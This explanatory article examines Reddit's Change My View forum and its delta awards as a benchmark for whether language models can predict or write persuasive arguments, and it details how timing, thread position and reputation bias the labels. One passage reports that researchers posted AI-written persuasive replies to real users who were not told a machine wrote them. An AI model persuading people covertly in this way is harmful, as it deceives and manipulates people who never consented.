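# Persuasion on Reddit's Change My View as a test of how well language models understand arguments

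## How Change My View works and why it became a test

Change My View (CMV) is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion they hold and invite strangers to argue them out of it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster answers it with a delta (∆), the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics, and explains what changed. Very few other online forums keep a public record of which arguments worked, so researchers have used CMV to study persuasion for about a decade. Some of them now use it to test whether large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can predict which arguments will change someone's mind, and whether they can write such arguments themselves.

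### The forum and its rules

Kal Turnbull started the forum in January 2013, on his 17th birthday. He was growing up near Inverness in the Scottish Highlands and suspected that he "might have grown up in a bit of a small-town bubble", as he later said in the BBC's *Change A View* (2019). Reddit lets users open their own forums (subreddits), so Turnbull could try the idea without founding a company. CMV had 100,000 members within a year and more than 700,000 by 2019, and *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) reports over 3 million users in March 2023. Topics range from reparations for African Americans to whether *Avengers: Endgame* made sense.

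According to Malone (2017), in *Change My View On Reddit Helps People Challenge Their Own Opinions*, a radio report for NPR, early discussions tended to go wrong in two ways. Some people called the poster an idiot, and the thread turned into a quarrel. Others said they agreed, which was friendly but gave the poster no reason to reconsider. The forum adopted rules against both.

*ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) reproduces the forum's full set of rules from its wiki. The original poster (OP) must state a view and explain the reasoning behind it in at least 500 characters. The OP must personally hold the view, be open to changing it, and be available to start talking with people within three hours of posting. Anyone who replies directly to the post must challenge at least one aspect of the view or ask a clarifying question. Users may not be rude or accuse the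 OP of being unwilling to change their view. A user who has acknowledged or even hinted at a change of view should award a delta.

These rules take care of much that a researcher would otherwise have to arrange. The 500-character requirement gives people who reply stated reasons to attack, and a model that reads the discussion years later can see the same reasons. The three-hour rule keeps the OP around while the replies come in. Direct replies have to disagree, so apart from clarifying questions, nearly all of them are attempts at persuasion. The forum also bars low-effort contributions, such as a link with no argument, but allows short replies that have enough substance.

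Not all of the rules existed from the beginning, as Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) point out in *Winning Arguments*, so the oldest discussions took place under different conditions from later ones. A reply need only dispute one aspect of the view, "however minor", so a delta can mark a change on a side point as well as a full reversal.

### One discussion, from post to delta

Tan and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a discussion that drew 54 replies, the average in their data. The OP wanted the law to permit tontines. A tontine is a pool of money that pays out every year in equal parts to the participants still alive, so each survivor's share grows as the others die.

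An original post and all the replies under it form a discussion tree, since the replies branch. A root reply answers the post directly and opens a line of argument. A challenger is anyone who writes a root reply or otherwise argues against the post.

The researchers print part of the tontine tree, including two root replies. The earlier one led to a long exchange between its author and the OP, eleven replies deep even in the abridged version. Both stayed polite, and neither changed their position. The OP immediately answered the later one with a delta, and DeltaBot, a program that runs on the forum, posted a comment to confirm the award. (DeltaBot also keeps a leaderboard of how many deltas each user has won.) Of the 17 replies in the excerpt, the OP marked only one as having changed their view.

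A case that Malone followed shows what a winning argument can look like. Liz Weeks had offended her mother by saying that cash was the most useful Christmas present she could get. She posted the view that adults should be able to ask for money, because a gift exists to make the recipient happy and cash does that best. Most challengers objected to the premise, saying it was cold to think of gifts in terms of what the recipient gets out of them, but 35 pages of this did not change her mind. Then someone accepted the premise but argued that cash does not always do the most for the recipient, because people do not always know the best thing to buy for themselves. Weeks thought this was a very good point and awarded the delta.

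All the challengers in this discussion were arguing with Weeks about the same claim. By Malone's account, the one who succeeded differed from many who did not in choosing which part of her reasoning to leave unchallenged. A reader who could have picked out that reply beforehand would have understood something about both Weeks and the argument. Researchers hope to measure roughly this ability in language models.

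### The Winning Arguments corpus

To measure it they need many such cases. Tan and colleagues, a group at Cornell University, collected discussion trees from the forum's first month, January 2013, through August 2015, leaving out those whose OP had since deleted their account. They released the collection to other researchers, and it now goes by the name of the Winning Arguments corpus. It comes in two parts:

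| | Training | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1 January 2013 to 7 May 2015 | 8 May to 1 September 2015 |
| Discussion trees | 18,363 | 2,263 |
| Posts and replies | 1,114,533 | 145,733 |
| Different OPs | 12,351 | 1,823 |
| Different participants | 69,965 | 16,923 |

The researchers looked for patterns in the training part and kept the held-out part for the final check, because anyone who searches a large body of text for signs of persuasion will find some that are there by chance. These would seem to work if they were checked on the same discussions. In a blog post about the data, Tan notes that holding out the more recent discussions has a drawback, because the community changes over time. A pattern that held in 2013 may have weakened by the summer of 2015 for reasons unrelated to argument.

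In roughly 30 percent of the discussions that Tan and colleagues used to measure how often people change their minds, the OP awarded at least one delta. The figure covers only discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the OP, so threads that drew little discussion do not count as failures of persuasion. OPs who awarded any deltas awarded 1.5 on average.

A single reply is far less likely to succeed than a discussion as a whole. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) uses a later and larger collection of 100,170 posts and about 5.8 million replies. Users had marked roughly 1 percent of those replies with a delta. The two figures are compatible, since a post drew about 58 replies on average and a discussion counts as a success if even one of them earns a delta. But predicting which replies succeed is a very different problem from predicting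 which discussions do, because a program that answered "no delta" to every reply would be right about 99 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing a winning reply with a losing reply to the same post and asking which was which.

Researchers still rely on the corpus, though it is old by the standards of the field. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, uses the threads from the whole period. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) uses a subset of 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments. Results published in 2026 about the newest language models can therefore rest on verdicts that at most about 14,200 OPs gave more than ten years earlier.

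### Why this forum and not another

Other websites, such as CreateDebate and Debate.org, also host debates, and psychologists have long studied persuasion in laboratories. Unlike laboratory subjects, people on CMV choose their own topics and argue without a researcher asking them to. Tan and colleagues name three further advantages of CMV and say the debate sites do not offer all three together.

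One reason CMV became a test is that many people try to change the same person's mind on the same issue, against the same stated reasons. Some opinions are easier to shift than others, so comparing a successful argument about films with a failed one about abortion might show only that people hold their views on films more loosely. On CMV, researchers can compare different replies to the same post. One OP, for instance, thought that drivers should be free to choose their own speed as long as they were not reckless. A challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless, and how courts and insurers would settle who was at fault after a crash. Another described a road where some cars do 35 miles an hour and others 65, and argued that drivers need to know what speed to expect from the cars around them. Both objections are sensible, but the second won the delta.

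The delta also comes from the person whose view was being challenged, and it marks a particular reply. Many collections of persuasive writing lack this information. Musi and colleagues compare CMV with a set of Yahoo News comments that crowdworkers had labelled as persuasive or not. Those labels record what outsiders consider persuasive language, but an argument that impresses an outsider may not persuade the person it addresses. If researchers knew only that an OP had changed their view somewhere in a discussion of 54 replies, they could not tell which reply to credit.

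The remaining advantage is that OPs have declared themselves open to other views. Researchers who want to compare successful persuasion with failures need a fair number of successes, which are rare in most online arguments. Persuasion is still difficult on CMV, where about 70 percent of discussions with a reasonable amount of activity end without a delta.

Who uses CMV limits what its data can show. Freeborn and colleagues warn that users self-select for good-faith debate and fluency in English, and that posts on polarising political topics and non-Western issues are under-represented. Tan and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply where people are less open-minded. Turnbull has responded to a related objection from Elon Musk, that the people who most need such a forum are the least likely to visit it, and he conceded to the BBC that some people would never use it. A test built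 on CMV is therefore a test only of what persuades people who have asked for counterarguments.

### From forum to benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare systems on equal terms. Tan and colleagues wanted to find out what successful arguments have in common, not to build a benchmark for language models, and they trained simple statistical programs that counted words and other features of the text. But their corpus had the two things a benchmark needs, a question (will this reply change this person's view?) and a recorded answer. Tan encouraged readers of the blog post to "design new interesting tasks" with the data, and others have since done so, using both the corpus and the forum itself.

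Three of these tasks involve language models. The most direct is predicting whether a reply will change the poster's view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on this by showing them a post and a single reply. OpenAI has had its models write replies to CMV posts, which human raters score for persuasiveness alongside replies written by people. For the extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the forum itself, to users who did not know that a machine had written them.

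These tests call for different abilities and rely on different people to judge success, even though each produces a number for how well a model does on Change My View. Prediction requires a model to recognise a persuasive reply but not to write one, and its answer is checked against the verdict of one particular OP. In OpenAI's test the model has to write the reply, but it is judged by raters who did not write the post and whose own opinions may not be at stake. Only in the live experiment did a model's own words reach the person who had asked to have their view changed. A model might therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

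## What a delta records and what it misses

A delta records the OP's public statement that a particular comment changed their view. The forum's wiki, which Tan and colleagues quote, asks for "an explanation as to why and how" the view changed, and DeltaBot rejects deltas with too little text. A forum moderator recalled in a 2015 reader comment on Econlib that the minimum was about 200 characters. Researchers who use the delta as a label usually keep only whether one was awarded, not the explanation.

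A delta is also a self-report. The forum does not ask OPs how firmly they hold their view before and after the discussion, so researchers have nothing to check the delta against. An OP can change their mind without awarding a delta, or award one and still believe more or less what they did before.

### One symbol for three kinds of change

Freeborn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of response: reversals, where the OP abandons the original view; modifications, where the OP revises or qualifies it; and concessions, where the OP grants a good point without fully changing their mind. Suppose an OP thinks schools should abolish homework, and a challenger argues that pupils forget what they do not practise. The OP would be reversing their view if they answered, "I was wrong, schools should keep it," and modifying it if they answered, "All right, I'd only abolish it in primary schools." If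 a challenger mentioned that homework shows parents what their children are learning, the OP might concede the point by replying, "I hadn't thought of that, though I'd still get rid of it." Under the forum's rules, this concession can earn the same delta as the reversal.

How often each kind occurs is unclear. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish the three kinds, but they try to predict the delta itself, which does not show which kind occurred.

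A delta can mark a very small change of view. The Next Web's *Reddit's r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019) describes an OP who wanted hospitals to admit overweight people by force, as they do some people with anorexia. A challenger replied that hospitals admit anorexic patients because of immediate dangers such as an irregular heartbeat, and that they would treat an overweight patient in immediate danger too. The OP awarded a delta and explained that this "speaks to a small part of what I've been thinking". Other cases are hard to classify. Liz Weeks, who defended asking for cash at Christmas, told Malone that the winning reply made "a very good point". She may have conceded, or she may have moved to the weaker view that cash is usually the best present.

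This causes a problem when researchers ask a language model to predict deltas. Chen and colleagues instruct their models to award a delta for "a total shift or a substantial adjustment" of the original stance, but the forum allows deltas for smaller changes. If an OP gave a delta for a minor point, a model that understood the exchange perfectly and followed its instructions would answer "no delta", and the researchers would score that answer as wrong.

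### Persuasion that leaves no delta

Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019) point out in *Changing Views* that someone may simply stop commenting once an argument has persuaded them, and that nobody else can then tell what happened. The record is the same whether the OP left convinced or bored. Freeborn and colleagues add that the delta probably misses private and delayed changes. Someone who changes their mind a month later is unlikely to go back and look for the comment that started it.

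Other replies, often late ones, fail because the OP never reads them. To exclude these, Jo, Poddar and colleagues (2018), in *Attentive Interaction Model*, keep only comments that the OP answered. Their training data contain 42,710 such comments, of which 1,890, or 4.4 percent, count as successful. Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022), in *The language of opinion change on social media*, do not apply this filter in their main comparison, and only 38,165 of their 3,690,687 comments, about 1 percent, have a delta. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since Jo and colleagues trained on the seven topics where OPs gave deltas most freely. Still, a good part of the apparent failures in an unfiltered dataset may be comments that the OP never saw.

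Sometimes several replies together change an OP's mind. One challenger might weaken the OP's confidence with a statistic, and another might then persuade them with a personal story. The OP may give both a delta, but if only the storyteller gets one, the statistic is recorded as a failure. Dutta and colleagues note that when several people are arguing with an OP, only the OP can say which chain of arguments worked. Even the OP's account may not settle which comments mattered. Jo and colleagues describe OPs who read a comment, answer it without a delta, talk to other challengers, and then come back and award the delta. Something another challenger wrote may have changed how the OP read the first comment.

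Users other than the OP can award deltas, but Tan and colleagues count only those from OPs, so persuaded bystanders are also missing. This restriction is reasonable because a bystander has not set out a view and reasons that can be compared with the reply.

Technical faults may also have affected the record. In the comment, dated 14 July 2015, the moderator mentions that DeltaBot had been broken for a few weeks and that a colleague was running a separate program to track deltas. Those weeks fall within the period from which Tan and colleagues took their held-out data. If the corpus is missing any deltas as a result, the replies that earned them are counted as failures.

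### Deltas that overstate the change

An OP can also award a delta without having changed their view. The forum's rules make awarding deltas a duty, and Malone reports that Weeks ended her post with one "as required". Moderators also enforce open-mindedness, partly at their own discretion. An OP who has argued with many commenters without conceding to any may feel obliged to award a delta. OPs can also use one to thank someone for taking trouble over a reply, or to end a discussion they no longer want to continue.

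There is little evidence on how often this happens. Monti and colleagues used a program to detect social signals in the posts and comments, including "status", which covers appreciation, gratitude and admiration. Posts that led to a delta from the OP were 46 percent more likely to contain such language. The researchers take this as a sign that these OPs approached the discussion with respect, but courteous people may also award deltas more easily, and the data fit both explanations. Requiring OPs to explain each delta probably prevents some that would be given only out of politeness, because an OP who was not persuaded at all has to invent a reason. The requirement does much less to prevent deltas for minor points, which are easy to explain honestly.

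### From the mark to a label

A researcher who uses deltas to train or test a model has to decide whether a delta labels the whole discussion, a line of argument within it, or a single comment.

Labels for whole discussions are the safest because they don't require deciding who deserves the credit. Monti and colleagues found at least one winning comment under 20,239 of 46,046 posts on social and political topics (44 percent). But such a label doesn't identify which argument worked.

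Tan and colleagues therefore label lines of argument for their main prediction task. They gather everything a root reply's author wrote along one branch and ask whether the branch won a delta. In the tontine discussion, people kept talking under the winning reply after the OP had awarded the delta. A program that treated the continuation as a separate attempt would record a failure, so Tan and colleagues keep only the winning branch when they study how long exchanges last. Dutta and colleagues also label chains of comments, because they take a delta to mark a successful stretch of discussion.

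Labels for single comments are less precise than they look, because they depend on assumptions about what changed the OP's mind. Jo and colleagues try to reconstruct the order in which the OP read the comments. They assume that an OP who writes a reply has read everything above it in that branch, and they credit the delta to the comment the OP read last. If an OP first answers a comment without awarding a delta and later returns to give it one, the comment stays labeled a failure, even though the forum displays the delta. *Change My Frame* (2024), a study of how challengers recast an OP's problem, avoids most of these difficulties by collecting only successes, namely direct replies of at least 100 characters to which the OP gave a delta.

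These choices can give the same text opposite labels. Suppose a challenger writes an opening reply, the OP responds with a question, the challenger answers it, and the OP awards a delta to that second comment. The opening reply then fares as follows:

| Study | What gets the label | The opening reply counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, prediction task | The challenger's line of argument | A success |
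| Dutta and colleagues | The chain of comments | Part of a success |
| Monti and colleagues | Each comment | A failure |
| Jo and colleagues | Each comment the OP answered | A failure |
| Chen and colleagues | Each root reply | A failure, if they select it |
| *Change My Frame* | Direct replies that won a delta | Neither, since it drops the reply |

Neither answer is obviously wrong. The opening reply did not change the original poster's mind by itself, but it may have contained most of the argument, and the second comment may have only cleared up one doubt.

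Chen and colleagues chose their scheme to isolate the effect of a single argument. They count a root reply as successful only if the OP answered it directly with a delta, and they pair it with a root reply from the same discussion that did not get one. They acknowledge that this introduces "asymmetric noise". The successful replies all received a delta straight away, but the unsuccessful ones include some whose authors won the OP over later in the exchange. A model is marked wrong if it picks one of these promising openings as the successful reply.

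Suppose that a share *q* of the replies labelled as failures led to persuasion later on. With equal numbers of successes and failures, a judge who knew exactly which openings led to persuasion would agree with the labels 1 − *q*/2 of the time. If *q* were 10 percent, that would be 95 percent of the time. The judge's Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, would be 1 − *q*, or 0.9. The eight models that Chen and colleagues tested reached 0.178 at most. For mislabelling alone to explain a figure that low, more than 80 percent of the recorded failures would have to have led to persuasion, which is hard to believe.

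### Whether deltas track later behaviour

If deltas mark real changes of mind, some of those changes should affect how people behave elsewhere. Tan and colleagues left the effect of attitude change on behaviour for later work. *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues, 2023) studied it by tracking OPs' activity across the rest of Reddit.

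The researchers chose 51 subreddits devoted to social and political matters and about 29,000 people who had posted on such topics on CMV over seven years, of whom 13,871 had awarded a delta and 15,026 had not. For each person, they compared the year before one CMV post with the year after. They counted someone as having left a subreddit if that person commented there before the post but not after, and as having joined if that person commented there only after. The two groups were about equally active on Reddit, so a difference in how often they joined or left subreddits would suggest that deltas reflect real changes of view.

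Overall, people who had awarded a delta were no more likely to change the subreddits they took part in than people who had not. Posting on CMV at all seemed to matter more. The odds of changing participation were 1.511 times as high for CMV posters as for similar users of AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum.

The researchers found differences for 7 of the 51 subreddits after correcting for the number of comparisons. One was The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which people were roughly 20 percent more likely to leave after awarding a delta. Most of the others, such as PoliticalHumor and LateStageCapitalism, are for political satire and memes. The odds of joining and of leaving these forums tended to rise together, so deltas were not associated with a shift in any one political direction. Across all 51 subreddits, the link between deltas and leaving was stronger where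 the language resembled that of satire, hoaxes and propaganda (a correlation of 0.46), as was the link between deltas and joining (0.39).

Petruzzellis and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict which subreddits a person would join or leave. Given only the text of the person's CMV post, it scored 0.20 on a measure of how good its top five guesses were, where 1 is perfect. Given the person's history of participation, it scored only slightly higher, at 0.23. These scores are weak evidence about deltas because the researchers ran this test only on people who had awarded one. The topic of a post may predict which subreddits its author joins or leaves, whether or not the author changed their mind.

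The study is observational, as the researchers stress, and its measure is rather blunt, since somebody who concedes a point about voting machines has no particular reason to stop reading political jokes. Errors in the delta would also blur the comparison, because some people change their minds without awarding one and others award one after barely changing their minds. So the lack of an overall difference does not show that deltas are meaningless. But the study gives only patchy support for treating them as signs of lasting change, and the researchers did not ask whether OPs still held their revised views a year later.

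### Persuasive and sound are different things

A delta doesn't show that the winning argument was sound, even if the OP awards it honestly for a complete and permanent change of view. The OP has to explain why the argument was convincing, but nobody has to check that its facts are right or that its conclusion follows.

Dutta and colleagues observe that an outsider can judge an argument's quality to some extent, but only the person it is addressed to can decide whether it persuades them. They mention people who keep their belief even after they have clearly run out of arguments. On CMV, a challenger who meets such an OP gets no delta, however strong the challenger's argument is.

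Jo and colleagues found something similar in a sample of discussions they read. Challengers often corrected details in the OP's reasoning, and this often had little effect, whether or not the corrections were valid. In one discussion the OP dismissed DNA tests as worthless, partly because a test had reported that the OP's mother was a quarter black although none of her grandparents were. One challenger disputed this example, arguing that known grandparents do not settle a person's genetic make-up. Another did not discuss the family, but explained how the stretches of DNA that such tests probably read can change between generations, and concluded that the tests have limits without being worthless. The OP gave the delta to the second challenger. Jo and colleagues suggest that successful replies tend to offer another way of looking at an issue without threatening the OP, which is quite a separate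 skill from being right. They base this on their reading of examples, without a count.

Freeborn and colleagues connect the gap to an old philosophical distinction between what should persuade a rational person and what does persuade people. A delta records only what does. Dutta and colleagues use Reddit's votes as a sign of argument quality, but votes don't measure what should persuade either, because they record what other readers liked. If a reply rests on a false statistic and the OP believes it, a language model that notices the error and predicts that the reply won't earn a delta is therefore marked wrong.

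## How timing, thread position and reputation affect who wins a delta

Two people can make the same point to the same OP and only one get the delta. Guo, Zhang and Singh (2020), in *In Opinion Holders' Shoes*, describe a discussion in which an OP they call Alice criticised random encounters, the surprise battles in games such as Final Fantasy. A challenger, Bob, replied that old consoles could handle nothing else and that the feature had survived because people liked it. Alice disputed the remark about consoles and ignored the rest. Two other challengers then debated with her whether random rewards make games addictive and whether that is good or bad. When Ella then mentioned that people who like gambling enjoy this sort of thing, Alice wrote that she had "suddenly got sentimental about the idea" and changed her view.

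Guo and colleagues think the exchange about addiction prepared Alice to accept a point she had passed over when Bob made it. That is plausible, but Ella may also have succeeded because she made only that point and gave Alice no claim about consoles to dispute. A reader who saw only the two comments, without the rest of the thread, could hardly tell which explanation was right.

The researchers also asked 29 US military reservists to rate the persuasiveness of comments in 72 discussions from 1 to 5. Comments that had won a delta averaged 3.42, and the others averaged 3.18. The raters often disagreed with one another, so differences in taste may partly explain why the averages are so close. Still, the small gap suggests that much of what decides a delta isn't visible to outsiders reading the comments.

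### Early entry, long exchanges and crowded threads

Early challengers usually do better than late ones, though Ella joined late and won. Tan and colleagues took posts with at least ten challengers and compared success by entry order, the order in which challengers joined the discussion. The first two challengers were about three times as likely as the tenth to win a delta eventually. Latecomers can read what has failed and try something else, but on average this advantage did not make up for being late.

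Tan and colleagues also counted how many times a root challenger replied in exchanges with only the OP. The chance of a delta rose with the first few replies and then fell. One of the roughly 3,000 exchanges with five replies from the challenger earned a delta, and none of the 129 with six or more did.

The rise in success up to four replies and the fall after that could both appear even if writing one more reply changed nobody's mind, so they don't show that challengers should stop at four. Challengers who wrote only once often did so because the OP never answered. Those who wrote again had usually received a response, which already shows some interest. A delta tends to settle the argument, so most exchanges that reach a fifth reply are ones in which the first four didn't convince the OP.

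Whether to adjust for the length of an exchange depends on what a study is trying to measure. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied whether challengers succeed more often when they express the same values as the OP, such as achievement or concern for others. Threads with a delta tended to be longer. The researchers did not adjust for length because the extra replies may be how a challenger's values and the OP's become aligned, in which case adjusting would remove part of what they wanted to measure. However, longer threads also give both people more opportunities to express values, whether or not anyone is persuaded, so length may account for some of the alignment they found.

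Crowded threads raise a similar difficulty. Tan and colleagues found that the OP was more likely to award a delta when more challengers took part, although beyond a certain point each new challenger added less. Some of this levelling off is arithmetic. If every challenger had an independent 3 percent chance of winning a delta, at least one would succeed in 26 percent of discussions with ten challengers and 46 percent of those with twenty. The second ten would add less than the first ten even though their arguments were just as good.

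More challengers might help because their number impresses the OP, or because they bring a wider range of arguments. To separate these explanations, Tan and colleagues looked at single lines of argument, where people mostly discuss the same point, and compared only those with two to four replies. Lines with one challenger led to a delta more often than lines with several, so joining somebody else's argument doesn't seem to help. The additional challengers sometimes disagree with the person they join. But a root reply that attracts several challengers may have been weaker to begin with, and Tan and colleagues do not claim a causal explanation for any of these patterns.

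### Why early replies do better

Several things could give early replies their advantage, and researchers need to treat them differently. Some are confounders, which affect both the feature being studied and the outcome, making the two look causally linked when they may not be. Adjusting for them makes a comparison fairer. Others are part of how persuasion works, and adjusting for those removes some of what the researcher hoped to learn. Still others are selection effects, which come from how replies get into the data or a comparison.

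The simplest explanation for the advantage of early replies is that the OP is still reading when they arrive. The three-hour rule gets OPs talking early but doesn't require them to return the next day. If an OP reads fifteen replies and then stops, the sixteenth fails however good it is. Attention therefore confounds any comparison of replies that arrived at different times. Researchers can reduce the problem by dropping replies that the OP probably never saw. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh keep a thread only if it ended before the OP's last comment anywhere under the post, so the OP probably, but not certainly, saw it.

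Jo and colleagues use a stricter filter, which drops every comment the OP left unanswered. OPs presumably choose what to answer partly on merit, so a late comment that gets an answer may be better than most late comments. A researcher who compares early and late comments only among those with answers could therefore underestimate the harm of being late.

Reddit orders comments partly by users' upvotes and downvotes. Early comments have longer to collect votes, so an OP who returns later and reads from the top may see them first. Tan and colleagues note that entry time still matters when the OP follows the post closely. This head start is a confounder because it helps a reply for reasons unrelated to its argument. But people also upvote arguments they find good, so adjusting for votes would remove some of the effect of the argument's quality along with the head start. Vote totals collected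 after the discussion are even worse, because a delta may itself attract votes. A researcher would need the vote counts from when the OP read the reply.

A late challenger may also find that someone else has already made the argument. In the discussion about speed limits, a tenth challenger who repeated the winning argument equally well would have told the OP nothing new. Arguments persuade partly by giving people something they had not considered, and adjusting for entry order would remove this effect along with those of lost attention. It is better to show the predictor what the OP had already read, so that it can account for the repetition.

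Guo and colleagues built a statistical model that goes through a whole discussion in order and labels each comment as a winner or not, using its links to earlier comments. It did 4 percent better on one measure of ranking and 9 percent better on another than a model that treated comments separately. The researchers left out discussions without a delta, so the model only had to find where a change of view occurred, not whether one did. The improvement is modest, but it fits their idea that a comment's effect depends on the ones before it.

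Some late replies address an OP who has already changed their mind. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* reports an average of 64 replies before the first delta in a discussion and 29 after it. The later replies usually count as failures, even though the OP may no longer have held the view they attacked. Dropping every reply after the first delta would remove this selection effect, but it would also discard some real successes, because some OPs award more than one delta.

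Finally, skill could produce both an early reply and a delta, because experienced users check the forum often and see new posts early. Skill would then be a confounder, and adjusting for it would only improve the comparison. Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis with first-time CMV participants, and early entry still helped.

*Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation* (Manzoor, 2020) also accounts for skill, by comparing each user's attempts with their others in a set of 947,181 attempts at persuasion on CMV. The same user's chance of success fell by about one percentage point for every 24 places further back in the order, when the average attempt succeeded only about 3.5 percent of the time. Users barely improved with practice, so experience cannot explain much of the difference either. But people choose which posts to answer, and may join a crowded discussion for different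 reasons than a quiet one, so the comparison is still not an experiment.

Studies of other features often adjust for the people involved but not for the order in which they enter the discussion. *ARGUS*, for example, tests whether storytelling is associated with deltas in 963,253 comments. It adjusts for comment length and for differences in how often commenters win deltas and how freely OPs award them, but not for entry order. If people tell more stories early or late in a discussion, the estimate for storytelling will include some of the effect of timing.

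### When order passes for skill

An illustrative calculation shows what this can do to a test. Suppose two replies to the same post are equally good, but because of order alone the earlier one has a 6 percent chance of a delta and the later one a 2 percent chance. Suppose also that one reply's success doesn't affect the other's. Researchers who want pairs with one winner and one loser will keep this pair only if exactly one of the replies wins. The chance that only the earlier reply wins is 0.06 × 0.98, or 0.0588. The chance that only the later one wins is 0.94 × 0.02, or 0.0188. Given that exactly one won, the probability that it was the earlier reply is

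0.0588 / (0.0588 + 0.0188) ≈ 0.76.

A predictor that always picked the earlier reply would be right 76 percent of the time without reading the text, while a perfect judge of arguments who saw only the texts would rate the two replies equally and score 50 percent. The earlier reply's advantage is this large because the test excludes pairs in which both replies fail, which is most of them. Excluding them turns a gap of four percentage points in success rates into a ratio of about three to one.

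Real pairs are less lopsided because few contain both a very early reply and a very late one. Tan and colleagues built matched pairs, using filters to make sure the OP saw enough of the replies. Entry order alone identified the winner in 54.3 percent of the pairs in their training data.

A language model that compares two replies without being told when they were posted cannot use the order directly, so timing mostly adds noise and lowers the score that even an excellent judge could reach. But the text can reveal the order. A reply that begins "as others have said" is not the first, and one that raises the most obvious objection may well have come early. A model could learn such clues from past discussions and become more accurate without learning anything about what makes an argument convincing.

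Length is also related to timing, because long replies take longer to write. Suppose two challengers open a new post at the same moment. One posts three sentences after two minutes, and the other posts six paragraphs after forty, by which time eight people have replied. If long replies still win more often, they do so despite arriving later, so a raw comparison understates how much the extra detail helps. Adjusting for arrival order would show how much length helps at a given place in that order. A challenger deciding how much to write needs the unadjusted comparison, because writing more also means replying later.

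The bias can also run the other way. If latecomers write briefly because others have already covered the main points, short replies will fail partly because they are late, and length will seem to help more than it does. A word count over the whole exchange also partly measures the OP's interest, because a challenger writes more when the OP keeps replying.

### How much a record of past deltas helps

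CMV displays each user's delta count next to their username. Someone with 200 deltas will probably persuade more people than someone with two, but this could be because OPs trust the number or because people who win 200 deltas argue well. In *Influence via Ethos* (2024), Emaad Manzoor and three colleagues tried to separate these explanations with data on more than a million debates over seven years. In a 2020 talk on the project, Manzoor described a debate as one challenger's attempt to persuade one OP.

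The researchers used an instrumental variable, a method for estimating a causal effect without an experiment. The variable must change the supposed cause, here reputation, and affect the outcome only through it. They chose a challenger's average position in earlier discussions. Challengers who often arrived late got less of the OP's attention and had fewer unused arguments to choose from, so they were less likely to earn deltas for reasons unrelated to their ability. If past position also predicts success today, and reputation is the only remaining link between them, then reputation must have an effect.

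Most of the work goes into ruling out the other links. People who used to arrive early probably still do, and arriving early helps in its own right. Users may also pick posts according to how early they expect to be. Manzoor therefore adjusts for the challenger's position in the current discussion, which leaves only the effect of past position. He compares challengers who answered the same post, so that some of them cannot look better merely because they chose OPs who were easier to persuade. He also adjusts for skill, which he measures as the share of earlier OPs the challenger had persuaded, and for the text of the reply. In simplified form, the model is

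success = β₁ × reputation + β₂ × skill + β₃ × current position + g(post, text) + error,

where *g* stands for whatever the post and the wording of the reply contribute.

To estimate how reputation affects success, the researchers train neural networks to predict success, reputation, skill, current position and past position from the post and the reply's text. They subtract each prediction from the actual value, leaving the part that the post and the text do not explain. They then use the remainder of past position to predict the remainder of reputation, and check whether the predicted differences in reputation go with differences in success. Past position strongly predicts reputation, with a test statistic above 3,000, where researchers often treat 10 as the minimum.

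According to the published study, ten additional deltas raise the probability of success by 31 percent of the platform average. Manzoor gave an earlier estimate of 26 percent in the talk, or 0.91 percentage points on an average of about 3.5 percent. In that version, the probability fell by 0.88 percentage points for every 24 places in current position. Only reputation has an instrument, so the figure for current position is an adjusted association and weaker evidence of a causal effect.

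The claim about reputation is causal if the assumptions hold, but one of them looks fragile. Suppose two challengers have both persuaded 5 percent of the OPs they argued with, but one usually arrived early and the other late. They count as equally skilled, but the latecomer did as well from a worse position and may be the better arguer. Past position would then be linked to present success through ability as well as reputation, unless the adjustment for the reply's text captures the difference in ability. It should capture some of the difference, but nobody can check from these data whether it captures all of it.

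### An experiment that hid the count

*Status Biases in Deliberation Online* (Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery, 2022) avoids this difficulty with an experiment run on CMV from 27 December 2020 to 5 March 2021. The researchers sorted 19,965 challengers who had won at least one delta into seven groups by their number of deltas, then hid the count for a random half of each group. A user with a hidden count looked the same as one who had never won a delta. The forum's software restored the count whenever one of these users won another delta, so the researchers ran a program every minute to remove it again. The forum's moderators and a university ethics board had agreed to the study, but the researchers did not ask the users for consent.

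Because chance decided whose count was hidden, the two groups of challengers should be similar in skill and in when they tend to join a thread. The researchers compared the groups on the share of posts where each challenger won a delta. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if hiding the count had no effect.

| Deltas before the experiment | Challengers | Change in success rate when hidden | p-value |
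|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 18,892 | −0.09 percentage points | 0.559 |
| 10 to 39 | 844 | +1.2 percentage points | 0.010 |
| 40 or more | 229 | −2.3 percentage points | 0.043 |
| All | 19,965 | −0.06 percentage points | 0.680 |

Hiding delta counts cut the success rate of users with the most deltas by 41 percent, from about 5.7 to 3.3 percent. It raised the rate for users with 10 to 39 deltas by 84 percent, from about 1.4 to 2.6 percent. There was no clear effect overall because hiding the counts made no clear difference to users with fewer than ten deltas, who were 95 percent of the participants.

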